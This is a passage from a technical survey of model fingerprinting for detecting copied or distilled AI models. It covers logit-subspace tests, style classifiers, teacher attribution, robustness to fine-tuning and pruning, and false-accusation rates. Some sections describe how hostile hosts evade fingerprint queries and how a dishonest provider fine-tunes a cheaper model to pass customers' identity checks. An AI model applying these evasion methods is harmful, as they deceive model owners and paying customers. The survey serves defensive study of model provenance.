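TOPF was the best black-box method for every victim model except Llama-3.1-8B. When Yang and colleagues set a threshold on some models and tested it on others, 94% to 96% of the verdicts were correct for the reasoning models and 82% to 90% for the rest. They recommend treating a match as supporting evidence, not definitive proof.

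### The subspace that contains a model's scores

Some services return token probabilities along with the text, which allows a much more exact test. The last layer of a typical language model multiplies a hidden state h, a list of d numbers, by a matrix W with one row per token to produce the logits, Wh. Google's open model Gemma has 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 numbers in its hidden state. Its logits therefore always lie in a subspace that has at most 2,048 dimensions and depends only on W.

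In the following example, the vocabulary has three tokens and the hidden state has two numbers:

| Token | Victim's row of W | The same row after a 90° rotation | Independent model's row |
|--|--|--|--|
| yes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| no | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| maybe | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (2, −1) |

If the victim's hidden state is (2, 3), its logits are 2, 3 and 5. The logit for "maybe" is always the sum of the other two, so every output lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. Now suppose an adversary rotates the hidden state to (−3, 2) and rotates the rows of W to match. The logits are still 2, 3 and 5. In general, a rotation R changes h to Rh and W to WRᵀ, and

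(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

The columns of WRᵀ span the same plane as those of W, so the rotated model stays on the victim's plane even if further training gives it hidden states the victim never had. The same is true if the adversary multiplies the hidden state by any invertible matrix and adjusts W to compensate. This includes the uneven stretching that lowers CKA.

With the hidden state (2, 3), the independent model's logits are 2, 3 and 1, a point about 2.3 from the victim's plane. An output of this model lies on the plane only if the logit for "yes" is twice the logit for "no". With 256,000 tokens, such a coincidence is practically impossible.

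Services return probabilities rather than logits, but the logarithm of a token's probability differs from its logit by the same amount for every token. The verifier can allow for this by adding a column of ones to W, which adds one dimension. A harder problem is that services list only the few most likely tokens. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, overcame this by using a setting that lets users raise the scores of chosen tokens. If a service lists five tokens, a user can push four new ones onto the list with each query, and so recover the probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens in 25,000 queries.

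The test can distinguish between versions of the same model saved at successive points in training. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one version of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and found that it lay in that version's subspace but not in those of the versions saved just before and after.

Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, used this to test ownership, with Gemma as the victim model. They collected 300 outputs from each suspect model, measured their average distance from Gemma's subspace, and counted how many dimensions they added to it.

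| Suspect | Average distance | Added dimensions |
|--|--|--|
| Gemma itself | 0.00008 | 1 |
| Gemma with fine-tuned attention layers | about 0.0001 | 1 |
| Gemma with a fine-tuned last layer | 670,000–760,000 | 11–22 |
| Gemma-2 | 550,000 | 300 |

Fine-tuning the last layer moved the copies further from Gemma than Gemma-2, which has the same structure but different training. The count of added dimensions still identified these copies, because Yang and Wu fine-tuned them with LoRA. This method changes a weight matrix only by adding a matrix of low rank, here 16 to 64, so it can add at most that many dimensions. (The procedure they print counts every output outside Gemma's subspace, which would give 300 for these copies too. They presumably added each new output to the subspace before testing the next.)

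Ordinary fine-tuning of the last layer has no such limit and could make a copy look independent. Finlayson and colleagues therefore call the test one-sided: a match is strong evidence of copying, but the lack of a match doesn't rule it out. The test also misses a surrogate trained from scratch on the victim's answers, because the surrogate has its own last layer. Gemma-2 was the only independent model in Yang and Wu's experiment, so the case for uniqueness rests mainly on the geometry.

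Subspaces are also easy to forge, because anyone who collects enough outputs can work out the subspace and adjust another model's probabilities to fit. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter test, which checks whether the logits lie on a particular ellipse within the subspace. Most models produce such an ellipse because they scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer. With known methods, the number of queries needed to reconstruct the ellipse grows slightly faster than d³, where d is the size of the hidden state, and the computing time grows as d⁶. For d = 4,096, d³ is about 70 billion.

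*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model using only the order of its tokens from most to least likely. A model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orders. The paper proves that building a matrix that allows a given set of orders is NP-hard, which means that no fast method is known. But a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001 made all 100 tested orders impossible for the new model. The ranking can therefore identify an exact model but can't be used to find modified copies.

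All these tests need token probabilities. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues report that services now rarely return them, presumably because outsiders can use the probabilities to steal a model's last layer.

### Classifiers of style

Language models also differ in style, including sentence structure, word choice and layout. A verifier can train a classifier on text from known models and use it to predict which of them produced the suspect model's answers. The survey by Xu and colleagues describes several variants. One uses word frequencies, another compares traits such as sycophancy, and PhyloLM treats sequences of tokens like variants of a gene to infer a family tree of models.

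Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DuFFin*, combine patterns in a model's replies to trigger prompts with its answers to knowledge questions. They report an AUC-like score above 0.99 on fine-tuned, quantised and safety-trained variants of four base models.

Longer texts make attribution easier. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) tested attribution on texts altered to hide their style. Under the strongest alteration, accuracy rose steadily with the amount of text and reached about 50% for full answers.

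Most such classifiers choose from a fixed list of models and have no "none of these" option. If a classifier trained to recognize models A, B and C receives text from a new, independent model D, its three probabilities must still add up to 100%. It might give A 70% simply because B and C fit even worse, and a reader could mistake that for strong evidence that A wrote the text. New models appear constantly, and Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, consider this a serious limit on the practical use of style classifiers. A verifier can add a rule for rejecting all the candidates, but setting that rule requires independent models that the classifier wasn't trained on.

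### Hosts that evade or imitate a fingerprint

Nasery and colleagues studied a hostile host that has a stolen model's weights and offers the model as a service. The host knows how the fingerprinting scheme works but not the owner's secret queries, and must keep the model useful to paying customers. The researchers tested ten schemes and measured the share of the owner's queries that failed to produce the expected evidence. The share was 100% for eight schemes, 94% for another and 65% for the last. In most cases, the model lost little of its usefulness.

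Most of the ten were watermarks, including Chain & Hash. The scheme with 65% was a statistical watermark like the French one described earlier. The intrinsic fingerprints, ProFLingo and the similar ROFL, failed because their queries look unnatural. GCG produces strings of seemingly random tokens that ordinary customers rarely send, so the host can recognise them and avoid answering normally.

Methods that use ordinary questions, such as TOPF, don't have this weakness. Wu and colleagues tried to reduce it by scattering the optimised tokens through the question instead of putting them all at the front. This made the prompts look more natural and kept the AUC high. Scattering the tokens also helped when half the prompts leaked and the adversary trained the model to stop giving the target answers. After enough training, the model gave none of the target answers to the leaked prompts, but it still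 gave at least 80% of the target answers to the secret prompts when the tokens were scattered over eight places. However, Wu and colleagues did not test these prompts against a host that had studied this layout.

A dishonest service can also imitate a fingerprint. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) considers a provider that charges for a strong model but secretly serves a cheaper one, fine-tuned to pass customers' identity checks. In the paper's experiments, weak models consistently passed representative black-box tests, at low cost and without becoming much worse at ordinary tasks. The provider could keep adapting as customers changed their tests.

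A small model can't imitate a much larger one on every possible input, but it only has to do so on the queries that customers use. Zhang, Li and Wang derive a bound for a single layer of the model. The average squared imitation error on the test queries can be made as small as

‖D‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …)

or smaller. Here D is the difference between the two models' weight matrices, r is the rank of the fine-tuning change, and the λs measure how much the queries vary in each direction, from the largest to the smallest. If a test uses many versions of "Which model is this?", nearly all the variation lies in a few directions. The remaining λs are then close to zero, and a small change to the weights is enough. More varied queries make imitation harder, as does a better classifier, but both cost the customer more.

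The imitator learned from the strong model's answers, so it is a surrogate in the sense used here. A match could therefore correctly indicate descent and still mislead a customer who wants to know which model is running. For that customer, the extreme sensitivity of token rankings is an advantage, but the service would have to return long rankings. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues needed the top 2,481 tokens to show that a ranking from Olmo 3 8B could not have come from the further-trained version of the same model.

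### Students trained only on a teacher's text

Papers on distillation call the victim the teacher and a surrogate trained on its answers the student. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that neither the similarity of their texts nor how well one model predicts the other's text was enough to identify the teacher reliably. Patterns in the order of parts of speech, such as "article, adjective, noun", identified the teacher with accuracy well above the 20% expected from guessing, but left much room for improvement.

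Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, explain that predictability alone is misleading because some teachers produce text that is easy for any model to predict. The paper therefore measures how much more predictable each teacher's text became during the student's training. Suppose that between an earlier version of the student and the current one, the average loss (lower means better prediction) fell from 1.8 to 1.2 on teacher A's text and from 1.0 to 0.9 on teacher B's. B's text is still easier to predict, but A is the likelier teacher because the student improved by 0.6 on A's text and only 0.1 on B's.

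With four candidate teachers, this method identified the right one for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained. Judging by the raw predictability of the text identified the right one for only two. They also found a more specific trace in OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which use unusual Unicode characters remarkably often, as do students trained on them. However, the main method needs token probabilities from both the student and an earlier version that had not yet learned from the teacher, and a verifier usually can't get either from a closed service.

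*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that uses only text. SCOUT counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, ignores those that all the candidate teachers use about equally often, and measures the student's distance from each candidate. It then checks whether each distance is unusually small for that candidate. Suppose the student is 0.30 from A and 0.28 from B, while the other candidates are on average 0.40 from A and 0.27 from B. SCOUT would choose A, even though B is nearer, because the student is much closer to A than the other candidates are, but about as far from B as they are. If no candidate stands out, SCOUT can leave the teacher unidentified.

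Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models made by further training two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, with both mathematical and conversational prompts, and correctly did not identify it as the teacher of the two base models from before distillation. Rawat and colleagues' method also got all 12 right with mathematical prompts, but at most four with conversational ones. When the earlier version it used for comparison had already been distilled from R1, it got only two or three right.

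These results show that a teacher's style can survive a lot of further training. But all 12 models come from one teacher and two parent models, and two of them were later trained on more of R1's answers, so the results are closer to one case than to 12 separate ones. Two base models are also far too few to estimate a false positive rate.

Other successes rest on similarly narrow tests. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) uses mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. It trains one such model to imitate the teacher's text and another to imitate the student's, then compares which subnetworks the two models use. It reports 100% accuracy from text alone, but it tested only one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and used versions of one small model as the students.

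Wu and colleagues trained a single Llama-2-7B student on 2,472 multiple-choice answers from Mistral-7B. The student's AUC against the independent models rose from 0.31 before this training to 0.88 afterwards. With the eight independent models listed for Mistral, 0.88 would mean the student scored higher than seven of them. The fingerprint also consists of multiple-choice questions, so a student trained on ordinary conversations might inherit less of it.

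*Every Model Leaves a Trace* seems to suggest the opposite, because its classifiers could easily tell students from their teachers, almost perfectly in the case of one Mistral student. Both findings can be true, since a student may write quite differently from its teacher and still be closer to it than to any other candidate. A test that requires the suspect to match the victim exactly will therefore miss most students, while one that ranks candidates can find the teacher only if the teacher is among them.

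## What fine-tuning and pruning do to a fingerprint

An adversary who has a copy or a surrogate of a model can keep changing it, most often by fine-tuning or pruning, and honest developers change models in the same ways.

### How each change moves the outputs

Let f(x) be one of a model's outputs for an input x, and let g(x) list how sensitive that output is to each weight. If the weights change slightly, f(x) changes by roughly the sum of the changes, each multiplied by its sensitivity. One step of fine-tuning on a new example x₁ with target y₁, using squared error, therefore changes f(x) by about

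−η × (f(x₁) − y₁) × g(x)·g(x₁)

where η is proportional to the step size. The change is large only if the model was wrong about the new example and if x depends on many of the same weights. Fine-tuning thus pushes outputs towards the new targets, mostly for inputs that resemble the new data. A fingerprint query unlike any of that data may get almost the same answer as before.

Pruning, which usually removes the smallest weights, changes f(x) by about

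−Σ wⱼgⱼ(x)

summed over the removed weights wⱼ. This sum contains no new data and no errors. Nearly every input depends on some of the removed weights, so pruning disturbs outputs everywhere. The adversary can retrain a pruned model to recover its accuracy, but retraining mainly repairs the outputs for inputs like the training data, and fingerprint queries are often quite different. Both formulas hold only for small changes, so they are a poor guide to long fine-tuning or heavy pruning.

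### Whether erasing a fingerprint ruins the model

Defenders of fingerprints usually argue that any change large enough to erase one would also ruin the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, for example, argue that an adversary can't fine-tune a language model to escape REEF without destroying its ability to write, because that ability comes from the internal representations that REEF compares.

The argument holds only if the fingerprint and the model's usefulness depend on the same behaviour, and if, as the change grows, the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable before detection fails. Checking this requires both the accuracy and the detection rate of each modified model, but several papers report only the detection rate.

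Finally, the argument depends on the owner knowing how much accuracy an adversary would give up. Waheed and colleagues set the limit at 5 percentage points, and Cao and colleagues stopped pruning when the loss exceeded 3 points. Both limits are conventions, and an adversary who could never have built a comparable model would presumably accept a much larger loss. Cao and colleagues expect the contest between owners and adversaries to continue until stealing and disguising a model costs more than training one from scratch.

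### Classifiers

Cao and colleagues tested IPGuard, which compares labels near the decision boundary, on copies that they had changed in six ways:

- They fine-tuned either the last layer or the whole network.
- They reset the last layer to random values and then retrained either that layer or the whole network.
- They pruned either single weights or whole filters (groups of weights that detect one pattern), and then retrained the network.

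On CIFAR-10, the four kinds of further training raised accuracy from 91% to 92%, and every copy still matched the victim on all 100 fingerprint points. But the attack was mild because it used the victim's own training data. The victim already made few errors on these images, so the first formula predicts little change.

Pruning up to 40% of single weights also left all 100 points intact, at a cost of about 1 point of accuracy. Pruning filters did more damage:

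| Share of filters removed | Accuracy | Fingerprint points matched |
|--|--|--|
| None | 91% | 100% |
| 3/16 | 91% | 100% |
| 4/16 | 90% | 99% |
| 5/16 | 89% | 94% |
| 6/16 | 89% | 85% |
| 7/16 | 88% | 71% |

No independent model matched on more than 9%, so even the last copy was easy to identify. But by the end of the test, the match rate was falling faster with each step, while accuracy was falling by at most a point. The results don't show whether the fingerprint or the model's accuracy would have failed first.

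Cao and colleagues summarised the balance between robustness and uniqueness in one number, ARUC. For a threshold τ on the match rate, let R(τ) be the share of copies that the test detects and U(τ) the share of independent models that it clears. Then

ARUC = ∫ min(R(τ), U(τ)) dτ

over thresholds from 0 to 1. It is close to 1 if almost any threshold would work. The ordinary AUC doesn't measure this. On CIFAR-10, for instance, fingerprints from an attack that alters images in many small steps matched on at least 9% of points for every copy and on at most 3% for every independent model. That gives a perfect AUC, but an owner would have to place the threshold in a very narrow gap. The ARUC was only 0.59, compared with 0.94 for IPGuard.

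ARUC still depends on which copies are in the test. Eleven of the 15 CIFAR-10 copies matched on every point, so the heavily pruned ones had little effect on the average. If all the copies had been like the one that lost 7/16 of its filters, IPGuard's ARUC could not have exceeded 0.71.

Geng and colleagues tested IrisFP, which places groups of images near the point where all the boundaries meet, against harsher changes. They altered copies of the victim by fine-tuning, distillation and adversarial training. They also pruned between 10% and 90% of the weights without retraining, pruned and then fine-tuned, and added random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With a ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-100, IrisFP's AUC was 0.953 after fine-tuning, 0.927 after distillation and 0.758 after adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the AUC was 0.982, 0.853 and 0.816, respectively.

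Distillation damages such fingerprints more than fine-tuning does. A fine-tuned copy starts with the victim's boundary, so the fingerprint is lost only if training moves that boundary away. A distilled model usually starts with random weights, and training pulls its boundary towards the victim's only around the inputs that the adversary uses, which seldom include anything like a fingerprint image.

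Adversarial training attacks the fingerprint directly, because it teaches the copy to give slightly altered images their original labels, as most independent models do. If the copy becomes better at this than the independent models, it looks less like the victim than they do. The table shows the AUC for adversarially trained copies of ResNet-18 victims. "Universal alteration" is Peng and colleagues' method, ADV-TRA uses chains of images that cross several boundaries, and "Altered mistakes" is Geng and colleagues' version of the shared-mistakes test.

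| Dataset | IPGuard | Universal alteration | ADV-TRA | Altered mistakes | IrisFP |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.511 | 0.346 | 0.025 | 0.531 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.621 | 0.677 | 0.338 | 0.221 | 0.758 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.612 | 0.716 | 0.158 | 0.203 | 0.816 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.067 | 0.946 | 0.475 | 0.837 | 0.704 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.316 | 0.411 | 0.173 | 0.488 | 0.545 |

For ADV-TRA on CIFAR-10, an independent model looked more like a copy than a real copy did in more than 97% of pairs. IrisFP did best on four of the five datasets, but on Tiny-ImageNet it was hardly better than guessing. It also had an advantage against fine-tuning, distillation and adversarial training, because the model's owner selects the images by testing them on copies changed in those three ways.

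These results contradict the assumption that a boundary fingerprint and a model's usefulness depend on the same behaviour. Customers mostly send ordinary images, and a model can keep labelling those correctly even if its labels for slightly altered images change completely. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, but Geng and colleagues don't report accuracies for their modified models, which also makes their pruning results hard to interpret. With a vision transformer as the victim, IrisFP's AUC for pruned copies was 0.829. If the copies it missed had lost 90% of their weights, they were probably worthless, and missing them wouldn't harm the owner.

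### Embeddings

Fine-tuning a surrogate for a new set of labels often changes only the classifier on top of the embeddings, so this can't affect a test that compares embeddings. Waheed and colleagues therefore fine-tuned both the classifier and the part of each graph network that produces the embeddings, using new data of the same kind. In a separate experiment, they extracted a surrogate from the victim and then a second surrogate from the first, so that imitation errors could accumulate. The table gives the average accuracy at each stage for the attack in which the adversary knows the graph's edges.

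| Dataset | Victim | Surrogate | After fine-tuning | After a second extraction |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| ACM | 90.6% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 87.6% |
| Amazon | 87.9% | 86.1% | 87.5% | 78.0% |
| Citeseer | 80.4% | 75.7% | 78.7% | 68.1% |
| Coauthor | 92.6% | 91.9% | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| DBLP | 69.6% | 67.4% | 70.6% | 68.6% |
| PubMed | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.2% | 82.9% |

GrOVe, which classifies the differences between the victim's and the suspect's embeddings, missed none of these surrogates. It also missed none from the attack without edges, where a second extraction lowered accuracy by up to 14 points. The most impressive result is for DBLP, where fine-tuning made the surrogates slightly more accurate than the victim and reduced their agreement with its labels from 83% to 71%, yet GrOVe still identified them from their embeddings. On Coauthor and PubMed, a second extraction barely lowered accuracy and GrOVe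 still caught the surrogates, so its success here doesn't depend on the surrogates becoming less useful.

Pruning had the opposite result. Waheed and colleagues removed between 10% and 70% of each surrogate's weights. On five of the six datasets, GrOVe began to miss surrogates once about 20% to 30% of the weights were gone, according to the paper's text, or 30% to 40%, according to a figure caption. Accuracy fell by more than 5 points only when more than 40% were removed. An adversary could therefore prune enough to escape detection while staying within the researchers' limit on lost accuracy. This is a counterexample to the assumption that a model stops being useful before its fingerprint fails. On the sixth dataset, Coauthor, GrOVe missed few surrogates until 60% of the weights were removed, perhaps because Coauthor is the largest dataset.

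The researchers then added surrogates with up to 40% of their weights removed to the similarity classifier's training examples. The retrained classifier missed almost no surrogates pruned by up to 40% and still caught every surrogate from single and repeated extraction. Its false positive rate fell from 3.4% to 1.4% on Amazon and from 2.2% to zero on ACM, but rose from 0.2% to 0.7% on PubMed. GrOVe's robustness to pruning therefore came from training the classifier on pruned surrogates, not from a natural link between the embeddings and accuracy.

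Waheed and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy deters adversaries from pruning more than 40%. But they don't report fine-tuning the pruned surrogates, which could restore much of the accuracy. An adversary might remove half the weights and then retrain, as Cao and colleagues did with their classifiers, and exceed the pruning range GrOVe is designed for while losing much less than 5 points of accuracy.

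Nandakumar and Chakrabarti report that CopyCop, which checks whether the victim's stationary points are also stationary for the suspect, remains stable up to about 40% pruning and then declines gradually. For GIN networks, it remained stable even at 70%. However, they divide each AUC by its value before pruning. For GraphSAGE on DBLP, that value was 0.64, so a normalised score of 1 would mean an AUC of only 0.64. They also report a trimmed mean over five datasets, which leaves out the most extreme results and could hide a dataset on which the method fails. The main paper gives no accuracies for the pruned surrogates.

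CopyCop's AUC also stayed stable while the researchers fine-tuned surrogates on a small labelled dataset. Accuracy stopped improving after 20 to 40 iterations, so an adversary would gain little from continuing with the same data. This is a mild attack, and the test doesn't show how fine-tuning on a large new dataset would affect the AUC.

### Language models

Of these tests, REEF's includes the longest fine-tuning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b with six models that other developers had made by training it further. The table shows REEF's score (CKA) beside the weight-based scores PCS and ICS.

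| Derived model | Further training (tokens) | PCS | ICS | REEF |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Llama-2-finance-7b | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7b | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| WizardMath-7b | 1.8 billion | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7b | 13 billion | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Code Llama 7b | 500 billion | 0.011 | 0.255 | 0.995 |
| Llemma-7b | 700 billion | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 |

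REEF's score hardly changed, even though 700 billion tokens is about a third of the 2 trillion on which Meta trained Llama-2. Zhang, Liu and colleagues doubt that anyone would train a derivative on many more tokens, since 500 billion took 25,000 hours of processor time. But Humain has since done so, training its derivative of MiniMax-M3 on more than a trillion.

REEF also gave high scores to pruned models. The Sheared-LLaMA models were made by cutting Llama-2-7b down to 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters and training the smaller models further. They scored between 0.93 and 0.999, and their scores rose with the further training. Three models pruned by removing individual weights scored above 0.998.

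The paper's most striking claim, that REEF works after 90% pruning, is much less useful because an adversary would have no reason to deploy these pruned models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not retrain them and describe their perplexity as particularly high, meaning that they predicted ordinary text very badly.

The results for merged models are also weaker than they look. FuseLLM-7b learned from the outputs of three models, and REEF scored it 0.9996 against Llama-2-7b, but only 0.67 against OpenLLaMA and 0.62 against MPT. Zhang, Liu and colleagues count all three as successful identifications, but Tang and colleagues found an average of 0.72 for pairs of language models from different families, so 0.62 is no evidence of descent. The three scores for another merged model, FuseChat-7b, match those of three Sheared-LLaMA models in the same table to four decimal places, which suggests a copying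 error.

REEF needs a model's internal representations, whereas the black-box methods of 2026 use only its answers. Ordinary further training does more damage to fingerprints based on answers. In Wu and colleagues' tests with Llama 3 8B, further development by people not known to be hiding anything removed more than half of the gap in target answers between the victim and the independent models.

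Yang and colleagues counted fine-tuned copies together with copies that had only a new system prompt when they calculated TOPF's detection rates, so the rates don't show how much fine-tuning TOPF can withstand. Neither result includes the change in each derivative's accuracy.

### Image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of many steps. If the procedure adds no fresh randomness along the way, the same starting noise always gives the same image. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting*, use this to fingerprint a model without changing it:

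1. The owner hides a 48-bit message in an ordinary image.
2. The owner runs the victim's procedure backwards to find a starting noise that leads to this image.
3. Running the procedure backwards introduces small errors that can destroy the message. The owner therefore adjusts the noise until the victim's image contains the message again, while keeping the noise close to where it started.
4. The verifier gives this noise to the suspect and reads the message from the resulting image.

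The score is the share of bits that the verifier reads correctly, averaged over 20 images. An unrelated model should score about 0.5. The five victims, which included three versions of Stable Diffusion, scored between 0.978 and 0.998, and the other models scored between 0.525 and 0.594.

Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the three Stable Diffusion models with LoRA and DreamBooth, two common ways of teaching a model a new style or subject. The scores stayed between 0.916 and 0.959. When they stored the weights in 16 bits instead of 32, the scores ranged from 0.898 to 0.998, and the PixArt-α model scored lowest.

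Pruning did the most damage, although the researchers tried only 5% and 10%. At 5%, the scores ranged from 0.912 to 0.972. Chen, Wang and colleagues say the scores stayed above 0.8 at 10%, but their table gives 0.705 for PixArt-α, or about 34 of the 48 bits. That is still well above the scores for unrelated models, but it is a steep drop for such light pruning. The drop may be steep because each of the 50 steps starts from the result of the last, so small errors can build up.

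The paper says that 10% pruning impairs the models but doesn't measure the loss of image quality, so it is unclear whether an adversary could prune further and still have a useful generator.

A host could also evade the fingerprint more easily, without changing the weights, by generating images with a procedure that adds fresh noise at each step. The score fell markedly when the researchers used one. Such procedures are in ordinary use, so switching would not ruin the images. The verifier also needs a service that accepts a chosen starting noise, a limitation that Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

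### Accuracy lost and detection left

The detection measures in this table are not interchangeable, because a match rate or similarity score describes only the copies, while an AUC compares them with independent models.

| Method | Change | Accuracy lost | Detection left |
|--|--|--|--|
| IPGuard (CIFAR-10) | Fine-tuning on the victim's own data | None | 100% of points matched |
| IPGuard (CIFAR-10) | 40% of weights pruned, then retraining | About 1 point | 100% of points matched |
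| IPGuard (CIFAR-10) | 7/16 of filters pruned, then retraining | About 3 points | 71% of points matched |
| IrisFP (CIFAR-100, ResNet-18) | Fine-tuning | Not reported | AUC 0.953 |
| IrisFP (CIFAR-100, ResNet-18) | Distillation | Not reported | AUC 0.927 |
| IrisFP (CIFAR-100, ResNet-18) | Adversarial training | Not reported | AUC 0.758 |
| GrOVe | Fine-tuning of the whole network | Usually none; up to 3 points | No surrogates missed |
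| GrOVe | Second extraction | 0 to 14 points | No surrogates missed |
| GrOVe, basic version | 20–40% of weights pruned | About 5 points at most | Misses surrogates on five of six datasets |
| GrOVe, trained on pruned surrogates | Up to 40% of weights pruned | About 5 points at most | Almost no surrogates missed |
| CopyCop | Fine-tuning on a small dataset | None; accuracy rises, then levels off | Normalised AUC stable |
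| CopyCop | Up to 40% of weights pruned | No figure in the main paper | Normalised AUC nearly unchanged |
| REEF | Fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens | Not reported | CKA 0.996 |
| REEF | 90% of parameters pruned | Severe (very high perplexity) | CKA still high |
| Starting noise (image generators) | LoRA or DreamBooth fine-tuning | Not measured | 92–96% of bits correct |
| Starting noise (image generators) | 5% of weights pruned | Not measured | 91–97% of bits correct |
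| Starting noise (image generators) | 10% of weights pruned | Not measured | 71–86% of bits correct |

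## False accusations and what a match proves

A comparison that ignores more of the changes that could disguise a copy also ignores more of the differences between independent models. Suppose a verifier plots each model's embeddings of three inputs as a triangle. A direct comparison matches two triangles only if they have the same shape, size and position. One that allows rotation and translation matches any triangles with the same side lengths, and one that also allows scaling matches any with the same angles. If the comparison also allows multiplication by any invertible matrix, every triangle matches every other.

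Testing more inputs makes accidental matches less likely, but it doesn't help if the verifier accepts any function as a disguise. If two unrelated models each give different inputs different embeddings, some function always turns the first model's embeddings into the second's. The function can look up which input produced an embedding and return the second model's embedding of that input. A verifier that allowed every disguise would therefore count nearly all models as copies of one another. The range of disguises it can safely allow depends on how much independent models have in common.

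### Whether independent models converge

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if their architecture, training data and type of input differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for this convergence overwhelming, though researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards. If the hypothesis is right, fingerprints that compare the geometry of embeddings may produce more false positives as models improve.

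Work on text encoders also supports this. In 2025 researchers introduced vec2vec, which learns to convert one encoder's embeddings into another's without needing any text that both encoders have embedded. This would hardly be possible if the two encoders arranged texts in unrelated ways. A verifier who applied such a translation before comparing embeddings could make an independent encoder look like a copy.

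Some of the similarity comes from architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights, but only 0.612 between trained ones. Two models can therefore look alike even before training. The lower similarity between trained models is encouraging for fingerprinting because it suggests that training makes models more distinct.

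*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions the evidence for convergence. Similarity scores can rise for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned, either because the models are larger or because the score is the best match from a search through many pairs of layers, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. *Revisiting* estimates this effect by shuffling the embeddings so that they no longer correspond to the same inputs, then measuring how similar the models still appear. After this correction, CKA hardly rose with model size. Larger models did agree more on which inputs are nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

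Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA when the score is a maximum over layers. They consider it an open question whether models converge on more than local neighbourhoods.

A list of nearest neighbours survives rotation, scaling and mild stretching, so it would make a robust fingerprint. But both sides accept that independent models increasingly share the same neighbours, which makes a match weaker evidence of copying. Distances may differ more between independent models, but an adversary can change them more easily. Similarity isn't necessarily low where it shows no trend. The unrelated language models that Tang and colleagues compared still had an average CKA of 0.65 after correction.

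But convergence is far from complete. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models reliably grouped related concepts, but only Mistral did so for true synonyms. A fingerprint can use such differences. GrOVe, for example, wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of independent graph networks, even though they were trained on the victim's data. However, those networks were small, and the hypothesis predicts the most convergence among the most capable models.

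### How often a flagged model is a copy

Even a low false positive rate leads to many false accusations if copies are rare. Suppose an owner tests 100 models, one of which is a copy, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. On average, the test flags 0.95 copies and 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 independent models. The probability that a flagged model is a copy is

0.95 / (0.95 + 4.95) = 0.16

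or about 16%. These rates are not unusually bad. Godinot and colleagues also allow 5% false positives, and at that rate their best scheme detected only 59% of the surrogates trained on labels. With those figures, the probability would be 11%.

The answer also depends on what the owner knew before the test. If, for example, the owner had already found a copied configuration file and put the probability of copying at 50%, the same match would raise it to 95%. The table shows both situations, with a true positive rate of 95% throughout.

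| False positive rate | If 1 in 100 suspects is a copy | If 1 in 2 suspects is a copy |
|--|--|--|
| 5% | 16% | 95% |
| 1% | 49% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99.9% |

A second fingerprint can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes errors independently of it, a model that both tests flag has a 78% chance of being the copy. Sending more queries for the same fingerprint may help much less if its errors are concentrated in particular models, as GrOVe's were.

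If only one in 100 models is a copy, the owner needs a false positive rate of about 0.05% to be 95% sure that a flagged model is a copy. To confirm a rate that low, the owner would have to test about 6,000 independent models without a false alarm. Few owners could assemble that many, so a match from a broad search is better treated as a reason to investigate than as grounds for an accusation.

### Which independent models set the threshold

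A false positive rate applies only to the kinds of independent models the owner tested. A dispute in South Korea shows what can happen when an accuser tests too few. In January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its language model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers inside a model. Digital Today reported that Upstage was one of five teams in a government project that was about to eliminate one.

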